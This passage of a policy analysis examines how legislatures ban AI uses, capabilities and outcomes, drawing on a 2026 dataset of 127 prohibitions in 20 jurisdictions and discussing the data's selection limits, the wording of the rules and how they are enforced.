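Reproductive cloning in Congress fits the five explanations worst. It provoked strong disgust, was easy to define clearly, and had few benefits to lose and almost no defenders, so a ban was likely under nearly every explanation. Congress never passed one, because legislators tied it to a second question on which they disagreed. How a legislature packages a proposal can matter more than any of the five explanations, as it also did when the EU attached its undressing ban to a bill already under way.

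### A count of 127 prohibitions

The broadest data on AI bans come from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper that Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues published in August 2026. It collects 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no company building frontier models, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom.

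The researchers found 127 prohibitions and coded each one by its target. Ninety target a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. For example, a government that fears AI will help someone make nerve gas could forbid people to use AI for that purpose (a use). It could also forbid models that can give such help, however people use them (a capability), or forbid the result, such as a poisoning that an AI system helped to cause (an outcome).

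This matters for prevention because a company or an official can test a model's capabilities before its release, while a forbidden use usually comes to light only after it has happened. Only about a fifth of the existing capability rules are binding law, compared with about half of the rules on use, and none of the 127 prohibitions sets a level of capability at which it takes effect. EU lawmakers deliberately left capabilities out of the undressing ban, writing in its recitals that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to make images.

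Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. In the same documents, Schwab and colleagues found 11 provisions on assessing the risk that AI will help someone obtain such weapons, at least five of them from the EU. So the contrast between the EU's undressing ban and California's disclosure law extends beyond those two places. When governments in this sample write AI rules about weapons of mass destruction, they mostly ask someone to study the risk.

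Rules on losing control of AI are somewhat more common. Ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks about limits on self-copying and about kill switches, and India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to go ahead when the risk is unacceptable. No two of these rules share a trigger or a threshold, so they would be poor models for a treaty on superintelligence.

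Prohibitions are most common in the areas of manipulation, children's safety and human rights. The researchers attribute this to existing law in these areas, which already forbids the conduct, identifies who must obey and provides a way to enforce the rule, so covering the AI version takes only an amendment. Britain fits this explanation well, since all 12 of its binding provisions on general-purpose AI are in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing.

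This is better evidence that legal antecedents matter than the eight cases provide, but it is still a correlation. The researchers did not record whether each harm had named victims or how many lawful uses each prohibition would prevent. Abuse of children has victims, and prohibiting it would prevent few lawful uses, so without data on those features the researchers cannot rule them out as the reason for the prohibition.

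### What the count leaves out

The researchers' selection criteria probably exaggerate the pattern. They included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or contained rules aimed at its particular risks. Most national laws against chemical weapons don't mention AI, so they are not in the data, but a deepfake amendment to a criminal code can be. The single prohibition on weapons therefore shows only that few governments have written an AI-specific ban, and making nerve gas with a chatbot's help may still be illegal under laws outside the data.

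Schwab and colleagues tested a related problem by repeating their main analysis without 12 documents that qualified only because they define generative AI, and they found the same pattern. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on those 12 documents, but the test can't show how laws that were never in the data might affect it.

They also left out the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models. A government that cannot supervise a model's training has an obvious reason to regulate how people use the finished model, so the choice of countries may partly explain the preference for use-based rules. Also missing are military and national security rules, which are a natural place for a rule on weapons.

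Only 64 of the dataset's 382 provisions use words such as "shall not", so at least 63 of the 127 counted as prohibitions must use weaker or more indirect language. Some require precautions, and others only recommend them. Only 85 of the 382 are binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. The count also treats each section of a document as one record, so it measures how much governments have written more than how much they have forbidden. An AI model proposed most of the codes, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

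### Wording and strictness

The dataset also records whether each prohibition is absolute and whether it specifies a way to detect breaches. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 (69%) specify none, compared with about half of the other 88 prohibitions. When a method is specified, it is usually self-monitoring by the regulated company. Only about eight of the 127 prohibitions specify an independent monitor.

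Schwab and colleagues summarise this by calling strict prohibitions "the least enforced", but they studied texts and did not observe enforcement. A law against murder does not need to name a method of detection, because the police investigate murders anyway. Some of the absolute bans are in criminal laws of this kind. Others are in ethics charters, where the lack of a monitor is more worrying because no police force will look for breaches.

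A prohibition can be worded absolutely without being in force. Every Chilean prohibition in the data is absolute, but all are in a bill that has not passed. The EU uses forbidding language in 28 of its 29 prohibitions, but 90% of them are conditional.

A mildly worded rule can also be strict in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that people who receive ministry guidance take it to mean "obey", although it is not legally binding. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence.

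The eight cases include mismatches between a rule's form and its practical effect. The EU's ban on live facial recognition works much like a licensing system for the police. Illinois's licensing law effectively bans AI therapists. The California bill that Newsom vetoed would have set a condition for children's chatbots that probably no company could have met. Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning when there was no such funding. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons outright, but Syria hid part of its programme from inspectors for more than a decade.

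How strict a rule is in practice depends partly on how likely it is to be enforced. If authorities caught one in 100 sellers of banned undressing apps and fined each one caught €35 million, the average fine per seller would be €350,000. If they caught one in ten companies that break the AI Act's high-risk duties and fined each one caught €15 million, the average would be €1.5 million per company, more than four times as much, even though those duties let the product stay on sale.

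The detection rates are invented, but a company that sells hiring software to known customers in Europe is clearly easier to find than an anonymous website abroad. But complying is harder on the maker of the undressing app, which has to give up its business, than on the maker of the hiring software, which has to pay for tests and paperwork.
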